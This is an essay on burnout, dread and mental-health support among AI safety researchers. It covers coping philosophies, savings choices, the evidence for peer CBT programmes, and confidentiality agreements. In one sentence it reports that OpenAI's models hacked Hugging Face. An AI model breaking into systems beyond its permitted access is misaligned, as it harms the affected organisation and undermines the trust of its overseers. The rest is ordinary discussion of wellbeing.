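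The comparison with the patient is imperfect because the patient has a doctor's prognosis, whereas informed estimates of the risk from AI range from almost nothing to almost 100%. If Ruth adjusts to near-certain extinction and the true risk is 5%, she will grieve for a future she will probably have. The *Slow Guide* describes its author's attraction to this mistake. Certain doom can be easier to bear than uncertainty, and bad news hurts less when there is no hope left.

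That author, who does think doom is very likely, accepts their dread instead of trying to feel fine about the forecast. They let themselves feel it during a good meal or an hour with their baby daughter, and find that it often fades if they don't fight it. A phrase tattooed on their wrist reminds them to do this. They adapted the method from acceptance and commitment therapy and related treatments, which teach people to make room for painful feelings while acting on what they value. Clinical trials support acceptance and commitment therapy for anxiety, depression and chronic pain. The method doesn't depend on a particular forecast, so it should suit people whether they expect superintelligence in two years or thirty.

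### Resting as athletes do

Greenberg uses the comparison with Olympic athletes to persuade people who care only about results. In *The 12 Levers*, a self-improvement book he wrote with the psychologist Jeremy Stevenson, he divides productivity into hours worked, output per hour and the importance of the task. If Ruth goes from 50 hours a week to 60 and tiredness cuts her hourly output by a fifth, she gets 4% less done. Spending one rested morning choosing a more important project could help far more than the extra hours. Greenberg admits that he keeps adding hours and has to remind himself that this is usually the worst way to get more done.

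This approach involves checking whether what people do to relax in the evening is restful. Many open social media to unwind and end up reading alarming posts about AI. Greenberg suggests replacing this with something that meets the need for rest and that they will be glad they did, such as a walk or a call to a friend. Catching up on work wouldn't count because it isn't restful.

He gets his news from a service that sends him one story a day, and on many days he doesn't read it. People who must follow AI for their jobs need more than that, but they can choose a few sources they trust to catch anything important, so they have less reason to keep checking. Respondents to his survey added that people should act on early signs of trouble, such as sleeping badly or waking up stressed, before they burn out.

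Unlike an athlete, Ruth has no race date and no stopwatch to show whether a rest day helped, so she can't easily tell how much rest is enough. Rodriguez said that some people in the community are suspicious of the word "sustainability", since anyone who wants an easier life has a motive to believe that rest is good for the world. Her answer is that a thing can be both pleasant and useful, which is true but doesn't settle how much rest is right.

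As with Salamon's advice about emergencies, very short timelines make less difference to how hard people should work than one might expect. A three-week sprint before an important vote or model release may be sensible if people know what it is for and rest afterwards. If the timeline is thirty years, hardly any deadline is worth working to the point of collapse.

### Working without guilt

If rest is acceptable only because it improves the work, a conscientious person can still feel guilty whenever they rest. Nate Soares, a former Google engineer who became a leader of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, wrote the essay series *Replacing Guilt* to help readers stop using guilt as motivation altogether. He asks them to find something they care about beyond themselves, to stop treating it as an obligation, and to accept that they are, in his phrase,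 half monkey and half god. One of the essays is titled "Working yourself ragged is not a virtue."

One of his tools is to make vague guilt specific. Andy Matuschak explains in his notes on the series that a person who feels bad about what they did should look for the exact action they wish they had taken instead. Suppose Ruth feels guilty about a wasted Sunday. If she decides that she should have spent an hour answering a colleague's question, she can do it on Monday. If she can't name anything, she has nothing to act on.

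Soares also wants rest to mean moving at a pace a person can sustain. He rejects the common idea that it means stopping and that people earn it by finishing their duties. At the end of *Replacing Guilt*, he replaces guilt with the habit of looking at the available actions and taking whichever seems most likely to lead to "a future full of light".

The habit of asking at every moment which action is best for the future could be as demanding as the guilt it replaces, and someone who has it may never feel free to watch a film. Soares also thinks desperation, which he calls a dubious virtue, is vital to motivation without guilt, provided it is directed towards a goal and not towards other people. A reader who already lives in a state of emergency could easily take this as encouragement.

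Guilt also motivates many people well for a time. Greenberg calls it "dirty fuel", a term he took from Stephen Zerfas, a guest on his podcast. High achievers are often afraid to give it up, so he advises them to try other motives on small tasks first. For example, someone who studies a subject because they fear looking stupid could plan a project around the part that interests them. Finding other motives matters most for people with long timelines, who would otherwise need to keep frightening themselves into working for decades.

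Guilt is sometimes warranted. If Ruth softened a warning and the company released the model, she may have done wrong, and finding a more pleasant motive for her next job won't put that right.

### Dying with dignity, or playing to win

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found MIRI, proposed a way to stay motivated when success looks almost impossible. On 1 April 2022 he announced on LessWrong that MIRI had a new strategy called "Death with Dignity". The title was a joke, but he was serious about most of the rest. He thought humanity's chance of survival was so low that doubling it would only raise it "from 0% to 0%". Since almost nobody can stay motivated by that, he suggested aiming to help humanity die with slightly more dignity, which a person can achieve.

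He defined dignity as the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival, so each doubling of the odds earns one point. If the chance of survival is one in 1,000, the first point raises it to about two in 1,000, and about ten points would raise it to one in two. A researcher who expects to fail can therefore still value a contribution that barely changes the percentage. The scale is more useful for keeping people motivated than for choosing between projects, because raising the chance from 0.1% to 0.2% earns the same credit as raising it from 50% to 67%, which would save far more lives in expectation.

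Yudkowsky asked people to keep believing what the evidence supports, even if it is awful. He said they shouldn't assume a favourite scheme will work just because everyone dies otherwise, or lie to keep other people's spirits up. He didn't ask for endless effort. He had worked hardest when survival seemed about 50% likely, knowingly burning himself out to some degree, and later let himself try a little less hard.

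Many readers found the post crushing, and one said it had brought them to tears. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* complains that the phrase "die with dignity" makes people think of terminally ill patients who have stopped fighting. In the comments, the writer adds that a leading alignment researcher had lost some motivation because of Yudkowsky's constant message that every plan would fail. But the original post led some readers to work on the problem themselves, because they could no longer leave it to the experts.

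The rival phrase comes from the card game Magic: The Gathering, where an "out" is a card that could still save a losing player. A good player works out which cards those are and plays as if one will come. The writer thinks this approach leads to the same actions as Yudkowsky's post but leaves room for hope. A person following it might spend the day looking for a new research idea or a policy that would allow more time.

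The comparison worried several commenters. They argued that nobody can list the ways humanity might survive as a Magic player can list the cards left in the deck. Someone who wrongly thinks they have found the only way may do something reckless to protect it, and ruin others they never noticed. One commenter added that it is much easier to think of a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves the problem, so the harm done by a few such people could outweigh the slogan's benefit to many others. The writer, who had warned against crazy or violent plans, replied that people drawn to them tend to be bad at carrying them out.

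Both slogans suit people who think time is short and the odds of survival are terrible. Someone who puts the risk at 5% and expects to have thirty years to work on it will probably live, so they don't need to practise dying well.

Yudkowsky, in *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (December 2025), gives a more personal account of how he copes. He considers the character who goes mad as the world ends a boring cliché and refuses to act that way. He keeps his attention on the world rather than on his feelings about it. He also decides to stay sane, which he compares to getting out of bed by picturing himself doing it and letting the picture turn into movement. He doubts that many people can copy him, and he accepts that someone with a chemical problem in the brain may need medication more than clearer thinking. One reader objected that avoiding melodrama isn't enough, because people whose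 sense of purpose came from leaving something behind may be calm and still have no idea what to do with their lives if nobody will survive to remember them.

### An ordinary life under threat

People worried about AI often quote *On Living in an Atomic Age* (Lewis, 1948), an essay about nuclear weapons by the novelist and Christian writer C. S. Lewis. Lewis told his readers to live as they would have lived among plagues or Viking raids. Even without the bomb, they were all going to die, many of them unpleasantly, and scientists had only added one more way to die. If a bomb came, they should be working, teaching, bathing their children or playing darts, not "huddled together like frightened sheep".

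The familiar passage ends before Lewis raises the hardest objection, that people fear the end of civilisation as well as their own deaths. He replies that the universe will eventually destroy all life anyway, so the bomb can only bring the date forward. He then argues that human reason and morality make no sense if nature is all there is, and that people must have come from somewhere beyond it. Many who quote the opening don't share this belief. One reader of the essay accepted the point about individual deaths but thought that dying out thousands or millions of times sooner makes a considerable difference. This objection doesn't undermine the opening, since being miserable doesn't postpone extinction.

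Lewis was also writing for people who could do almost nothing about the bomb. A safety researcher may be able to do something about AI, so playing darts can feel like neglect. But Lewis's list includes work too, and he thought people who want to survive at any cost are especially likely to destroy what they are trying to save.

*A defence of slowness at the end of the world* describes a similar choice by someone who has thought hard about short timelines. The writer says this thinking has sharpened their appreciation of the world. They sometimes slip back into what they call the Fast World, and on the whole they intend to carry on as normal.

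The *Slow Guide* is by someone who became a parent in 2024 despite expecting disaster within a decade or two. They can't promise their daughter that she will reach adolescence. In a letter to the daughter, the author's wife hoped to give her a good childhood and "a house filled with love", even if they couldn't give her a good world. In the replies to *Mourning a life without AI*, one person argued that neither superintelligence nor a high risk of extinction is a reason to give up on a family, since parents have always raised children for a world unlike their own. That argument addresses the worry that the future will be strange better than the worry that a child may not live to grow up. The second worry depends on the timeline, since a couple who expect superintelligence in thirty years would have time to raise a child to adulthood first.

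People disagree about savings as well. Tangermann's *AI Experts No Longer Saving for Retirement* reports, citing The Atlantic, that Soares has stopped saving for retirement because he doesn't expect the world to be around. This makes sense only for someone nearly as sure as he is. A person who sees a 20% chance that money will be useless by the time they retire still has 80% of the usual reason to save. In *Rational retirement plans*, the writer can imagine futures in which savings matter and others in which they don't, and saves mainly because it feels normal and costs them little.

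Others think AI is a reason to save more. In the discussion of *Eleven practical ways to prepare for AGI*, one person would rather keep $1,000 than spend it if it might become $1 million by 2040. That would take growth of about 64% a year for fourteen years, and the same person isn't sure money will still be worth anything. A commenter on *How much money should we be saving for retirement?* plans to buy shares in companies developing advanced AI, so they gain something if AI takes their job. Another reader advised them to diversify. The shares would be no use in a catastrophe and could fall sharply even without one.

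The *Slow Guide* seems to conflict with Greenberg's advice about news, but it should be possible to follow both. Its author thinks almost everyone looks away from the danger too much, and would rather look too much, even if it hurts. A person can spend an hour a week thinking honestly about extinction without checking X forty times a day.

Greenberg also suggests that people at dinner with relatives talk about how the work affects them rather than argue about whether AI is dangerous. An argument usually pushes people apart, but someone who thinks the danger is nonsense may still sympathise with "I have to think about this all day and it disturbs me." Rodriguez wasn't convinced this would work on all of her own friends and family.

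### Stepping back or leaving

Woods thinks people should stop work that is too unlikely to help, but in *Burnout, depression, and AI safety* she also advises those whose work is unlikely to succeed but worth trying. She suggests they choose a version they enjoy, so that they will have had a good time even if it fails. She also recommends spending more time with hopeful people and one to three minutes a day picturing the plan succeeding, perhaps while brushing their teeth. Picturing success might lift someone's mood, but it is in some tension with Yudkowsky's warning against living in an imaginary world where one's plan works.

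The *Slow Guide* says a good person wouldn't retire to the countryside now, because it isn't certain enough that all is lost and they would want to be in a position to use any unexpected luck. In its view, people can reasonably spend more time on hobbies when their work has little chance of helping and work harder when it has more, which gives them a reason to step back without leaving.

Greenberg's remarks on depression give a different reason for caution. In behavioural activation, a treatment for depression with good support from trials, patients list things they used to enjoy, do them even if they expect to feel nothing, and record how it went. They usually enjoy them more than they predicted. So someone who quits may feel worse if they lie at home reading about AI, but much better if they start coaching football. The treatment changes what people do with their days, so they don't have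 to decide first whether humanity is doomed.

Going back can also be harder than people expect. One person left a job working with children, which they were good at, for a career that effective altruists considered more important. Both the move and the attempt to return went badly. They could no longer do the old job as well, and the family support they had counted on was gone. This happened in the wider effective altruism movement, not specifically in AI safety, but someone who moved into AI safety could run into the same trouble. Keeping a professional licence current or staying in touch with old colleagues takes little time or money. It helps most for people with long timelines, who may need another twenty years of work. Someone who expects only two more years may care more about spending them with their family, and would lose a good deal by staying in a job they no longer believe in.

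### Calm and alarm

Some people distrust all this advice because researchers who learn to feel calm may stop noticing that the situation calls for something unusual. One person who wants more psychological help for AI safety workers lists "business as usual" as a problem alongside stress and defeatism, because some people don't push themselves hard enough. The *Slow Guide* says it is legitimate to feel better by changing the world or correcting a false belief, but not by deceiving oneself or filling one's attention with distractions.

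Others are more afraid of what alarm will lead people to do. The same person who criticised business as usual reports that after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a few people began saying "we are in the endgame". This person believes desperate measures are needed, but also expects some people without support to do things harmful enough to cancel out everyone else's good work.

In a reply on LessWrong, one writer argued that the right attitude depends on how much time is left, how hard it is to make AI safe and which dangers are most likely. The writer had longer and less certain timelines, and pointed out that psychological help suited to one forecast could do harm under another, but was optimistic that some ways of organising one's mind would be healthy and clear-sighted under most.

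The reply is right that timelines should affect people's plans. Someone who expects superintelligence in two years should probably drop a ten-year research programme, and being calm would harm them if it kept them from noticing this. Someone who expects it in thirty years can work more slowly, and would lose more by exhausting themselves in the first three. But the two may not need different amounts of fear. A surgeon in an emergency can work faster than usual without being terrified, and people with short timelines have less time to fix a rash mistake.

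The *Quick Guide* told frightened readers in 2022 not to act rashly or unilaterally, which is good advice under almost any forecast. If Ruth thinks of a drastic plan at midnight, she can wait until morning and show it to a colleague who disagrees with her. One night is a short delay even if she has only two years left.

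## Therapy, peer groups and help from employers

Ruth could try most of these coping methods alone, but people who are exhausted or depressed often struggle to organise their own recovery. Several groups offer more structured help, mostly for effective altruists in general. People in AI safety with no ties to that movement may never come across it.

### Finding a therapist or coach

In a mental health survey of 303 effective altruists, 30% thought they could benefit from a service that helped them find care. According to Mental Health Navigator (2025), volunteers started one in October 2019. They published lists of recommended therapists, talked to people individually, and looked for help that suited each person's needs, location and insurance.

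The individual advice service closed for good in early 2024. Each adviser cost £400 to £500 to recruit and train, and most of them moved on to new jobs. The directory survives, with one table for therapists and another for coaches. According to Mental Health Navigator's *Mental health providers and resources*, users can sort it by cost, location, specialty and availability, and read reviews from other effective altruists. Those reviews can show that clients liked a therapist, but not that they got better. Hazell, who wrote the 2026 post on anxiety in AI safety, didn't find the directory very helpful when he was looking for a therapist. He would like a vetted network of clinicians who have worked with AI safety clients.

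### Rethink Wellbeing's groups

The best-documented programme is the CBT Lab, run by Rethink Wellbeing, a nonprofit founded in 2023. Four to six people meet online for 90 minutes a week over eight weeks, then once more in week 12. A trained volunteer leads each group, and a clinical psychologist supervises the programme. Between meetings, participants read a workbook and practise its techniques on problems such as perfectionism, procrastination and anxiety. The meetings, reading and practice together take four to five hours a week. The winter 2026–27 round is free, apart from a $200 deposit that participants get back if they attend eight of the nine sessions and complete the surveys.

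Rethink Wellbeing's operations lead told Hazell that the programme could add four to eight productive hours to a person's week. The organisation's *How the CBT Lab Amplifies Effective Altruists' Impact* explains how it arrived at eight hours for 2024. Participants reported working 2.7 hours more a week. They also rated themselves about 19% more productive while working, which the organisation converted into another 5.2 hours. So most of the gain is a change in how productive people felt. The extra 2.7 hours aren't clearly a benefit either, since some participants may have joined because they couldn't stop working.

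Of the 59 people who started the standard programme that year, eight dropped out and three more didn't complete the week-12 survey, so the estimate is based on 48 people. If the missing 11 gained nothing, the average gain falls from about eight hours to a little over six.

Rethink Wellbeing has since evaluated three years of the programme with a university partner. *Effectiveness of “The CBT Lab”, a Guided Group-Based Self-Help Program* (Kuhlmeier, Bernecker and colleagues, 2026) covers 218 participants recruited from effective altruism. Over 12 weeks, self-reported productivity rose by 0.37 to 0.52 standard deviations, depending on the year, and positive mental health by 0.59 to 0.70. Scores on the PHQ-8, the depression scale described earlier minus one question, fell by about two points. In 2025, for example, they fell from 8.6 to 6.2. Anxiety fell clearly only in 2025.

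None of these people were compared with an untreated group. Many people sign up for help when they feel worst, and some would have felt better three months later anyway. People who join a programme that advertises higher productivity may also be inclined to think they have become more productive. In 2023 Rethink Wellbeing planned a randomised trial for the following year, but the registration of the 2024 study, *Global Controlled Trial on Effects of an Online Self-Help Program*, lists it as non-randomised, and participants chose their own format. Rethink Wellbeing still calls this a controlled trial but says that the results aren't causal estimates.

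In the 2024 study, the format with less guidance had much worse attendance, 51% against 81%, but Kuhlmeier and colleagues found no reliable difference between the formats in how participants felt at week 12. With only 43 people in one format and 57 in the other, they could easily have missed a moderate difference.

### Controlled studies of similar programmes

Controlled studies suggest that this kind of help can improve mood. In one study of about 60 health sciences students with mild to moderate depressive symptoms, those who received peer counselling based on CBT improved more than the control group. The difference was still there a month later.

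The evidence that such support makes people work better is weaker. A peer-support programme for university students reduced stress, anxiety and depression compared with a control group, even when researchers counted everyone assigned to it, but it had no effect on students' satisfaction or engagement with their studies. An economic study of a mental health app found that access improved an index of employment, absence and hours worked by 0.10 standard deviations. That is far less than the CBT Lab's self-reported gain, though the two measures are different.

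A smaller gain might still be worthwhile. Twelve weeks at four to five hours a week is roughly 50 hours. Ruth would recover that time in under seven weeks if she really gained eight hours a week afterwards, but she would need most of a year if she gained only one hour a week. Even then, she might reasonably join just to feel better.

One effective altruist worried that participants would feel expected to become more productive, a pressure many already suffer from. The programme manager replied that talk of productivity attracts people, but the sessions let participants work on the belief that they must be productive to have any worth. This is a sensible way to run the sessions, though the advertising may still put off people too tired to want another target.

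Peer groups also have limits. *Mood Lifters* (Votta and Deldin, 2022) describes a peer-led programme that excludes people with active suicidality, mania or psychosis. Anyone with these symptoms needs professional care, and needs it urgently if they might harm themselves.

### Eighty providers and few clients

*Every EA Should at Least Try Coaching and/or Therapy*, a 2026 post by a coach, counts 80 coaches and therapists serving effective altruists and says the people who most need their help aren't using it. A coach who replied to Hazell, possibly the same person, had received maybe a dozen inquiries from effective altruists outside conferences in nearly five years and formally coached fewer than half of them. Yet Rethink Wellbeing reports that 74% of effective altruists with poor mental health have unmet needs.

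Demand may not be quite as low as it looks. The coach admits doing little to attract clients. If all 80 providers had each received a dozen inquiries over five years, there would have been about 190 a year, a fair number for a small community. And at a conference in Berkeley, the 2026 post's author spent most of some two dozen meetings coaching people, who didn't have to search a directory, pay or decide that they needed a therapist.

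Few people even contact the listed providers, which the coach blames on stigma. The coach says people in a high-achieving culture hide their struggles, so others think they are unusual for struggling. Cost is also an obstacle. At $100 to $200 an hour, 12 sessions cost $1,200 to $2,400, which is a lot for someone between fellowships. But cost doesn't explain why so few make contact, because nearly all the providers offer a free first session and many charge less to people with low incomes.

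Others may not know that help exists. Rethink Wellbeing's operations lead said its main constraint was reaching people, because it advertises mostly on forums, in Slack groups and through organisations where it has contacts. More than 60% of respondents to a 2023 survey cited by Rethink Wellbeing preferred peer groups, so a long list of individual coaches wouldn't meet their needs.

Doubt that outsiders will understand probably matters more in AI safety than in most fields. In *Knowing Too Much Alone*, a coach describes clients who feel they must explain timelines and the ways AI could go wrong before they can talk about being anxious. With friends, they end up either giving a 20-minute explanation or being quickly reassured that somebody must have it under control. Some also expect ridicule. The coach acknowledges a professional interest in the problem and knows of no study of it in AI safety.

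### Secrecy agreements

No published agreement or first-hand account seems to show an AI company forbidding staff to talk to a therapist about work. Some people nevertheless believe that confidentiality prevents staff from discussing their work with an outside therapist. When a LessWrong post made this claim, a reader asked whether OpenAI really forbids it or whether the case was hypothetical.

The closest evidence is an old OpenAI exit agreement. According to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, it barred departing employees from disclosing its terms "to any other person directly or indirectly". Read literally, that would stop someone from showing the agreement to a therapist, but not from telling the therapist that the job had frightened them. The agreement also restricted criticism of the company, and several former employees have since said that OpenAI released them from it.

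Acas, the public body that advises British employers and workers, says employers should tell staff who sign non-disclosure agreements that they can still speak to healthcare professionals, including counsellors and therapists. This doesn't entitle an AISI tester to share classified details, but a therapist rarely needs them. Ruth could say that her manager had pressed her to soften a warning, and leave out the model's name and the flaw.

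Badly written agreements can still silence people. Acas' *Using non-disclosure agreements* gives the example of an accountant whose contract forbids discussing anything at work "with anyone at all", and who therefore feels unable to get legal advice about discrimination. A worried researcher could similarly believe, wrongly, that a contract rules out talking to a therapist about work. Employers could prevent this by stating in the contract what staff may tell a therapist.

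### Fellowships and employers

Many fellowships now employ community health staff, whom participants can talk to about conflicts, stress or trouble settling in. These staff aren't usually counsellors, and one advocate of more psychological help says they rarely have time to do more than react to problems. MATS also gives each fellow a research manager. *What I Like About MATS and Research Management* explains that fellows typically discuss research with their mentor for 30 minutes a week, while the manager helps with nearly everything else, including job applications, disputes and sleep.

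Such a manager can notice trouble early, since the fellow doesn't have to ask for a special meeting. But the manager also helps MATS track fellows' engagement, so a fellow hoping for an extension may not want to admit that they haven't worked properly for a fortnight. Someone writing about community health at MATS has argued for staff who focus on supporting people rather than evaluating them. This would help if fellows believed the two roles were separate.

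Some employers give staff a personal wellbeing budget, though many small organisations can't afford one. Nonlinear, a nonprofit, offered to pay for therapy for people who earned less than $100,000 and whose employer didn't cover it. AISI staff took part in Rethink Wellbeing's programmes in 2024. Nobody seems to have published figures on whether any of these benefits reduce burnout or keep people in their jobs.

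*Mental health support for those working on AI risks and policy?* proposes building therapy into fellowships, adding regular support inside organisations and offering free services to everyone else, for about $300,000 in total. At $100 to $200 an hour, that would buy 1,500 to 3,000 sessions, or roughly one for each research fellow expected in 2026. One session could help someone decide whether they need more, but it isn't a course of treatment.

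### What the lost work might be worth

Hazell argues that because the field already spends a great deal on bringing in new people, it should also be willing to spend much more on helping its existing workers work well. He asked Fable 5, an AI model made by Anthropic, how much output AI safety loses to mental health problems. It estimated 6% to 7%, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between about 3% and 13%. In a field of about 1,100 full-time workers, that is equivalent to losing around 70 people, with a range of 33 to 143.

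Very little evidence supports these numbers. Hazell only skimmed the model's report, and he guesses that the real loss is larger. In Greenberg's survey, 52% said their difficulties at least moderately hurt their productivity, but nobody measured how much less they got done. If these respondents account for the whole loss, each would have to lose about an eighth of their output, or five hours in a 40-hour week. That is believable, but so is half or twice as much. People in every profession lose some work to poor mental health, so the field couldn't expect to recover the whole loss.

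If the estimate is right, a programme that reached a third of the people affected and restored half of the output they lose would be like adding about 12 full-time workers, or roughly one percentage point of the field's output. Hazell thinks such an improvement should be worth at least millions of dollars and maybe tens of millions, though he calls his calculation "fake math". If a worker costs $200,000 a year, 12 cost $2.4 million, so tens of millions would make sense only if the benefit lasted for years or the workers were worth far more than they cost. The argument is good enough to justify paying for a proper trial, which could simply randomise which applicants start the CBT Lab now and which wait three months.

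### Specialists or outsiders

A therapist who already knows the arguments about AI can start with the client's fear. They may also be able to tell a widely shared worry from a chain of unlikely events that has frightened a newcomer. Rethink Wellbeing says that tailoring help to a group can make it up to four times as effective, but this claim relies on research on other groups. Nobody has compared how well specialists and ordinary therapists help AI safety workers.

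It also matters how independent therapists and peers are from the person they are helping. A specialist therapist who shares a client's forecast about AI may be slow to question it, and the earlier trouble at Leverage shows the risk of letting colleagues act as therapists. In a small field, a member of someone's peer group may later become their manager or funder. Rethink Wellbeing tries to put current colleagues in separate groups and lets people use aliases online, but it can't predict who will work together in the future. One effective altruist found it easier to be honest about their feelings with a therapist outside the movement.

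From speaking with a few people, Emily Jennings, who helped run the Mental Health Navigator, thinks a coach who understands effective altruism is more useful for some career problems, while ordinary professionals who are willing to listen seem fine for diagnosis and therapy. This is reasonable, since a therapist doesn't need to understand neural networks to treat insomnia or depression. If Ruth spends one session in 12 explaining her work, she loses some time but has a much wider choice of therapists. A short introduction to AI safety that clients could send ahead might save even that session.

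### Therapy or better management

Neither kind of therapist can change a launch date. AISI staff who join a support group might sleep better, but they will still have too little time to test the next model. If Ruth's trouble is her workload or a manager who ignores her reports, treating only her leaves the next person in her job with the same problem. Besides therapy, Hazell recommends training managers to support their staff, and he suspects much of the solution is to change the field's norms about rest and hard work.

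Better management would probably help people worn down by impossible deadlines or vague instructions much more than it would help someone who is clinically depressed, or who lies awake thinking about extinction even after a reasonable day at work.

Some changes would help without requiring anyone to say they are struggling. One person hoping to enter the field suggests that new employees write down what they need to stay well, such as hobbies and time off, and share it with their team before the work gets busy. Another reader of Hazell's post had worked in a different safety-critical industry, where people responsible for similar problems at rival organisations met regularly. They discussed technical and operational questions, as far as commercial secrecy allowed, and nobody thought of the meetings as peer support. But the reader later realised that the meetings had helped by making them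 no longer feel alone with a difficult safety problem.
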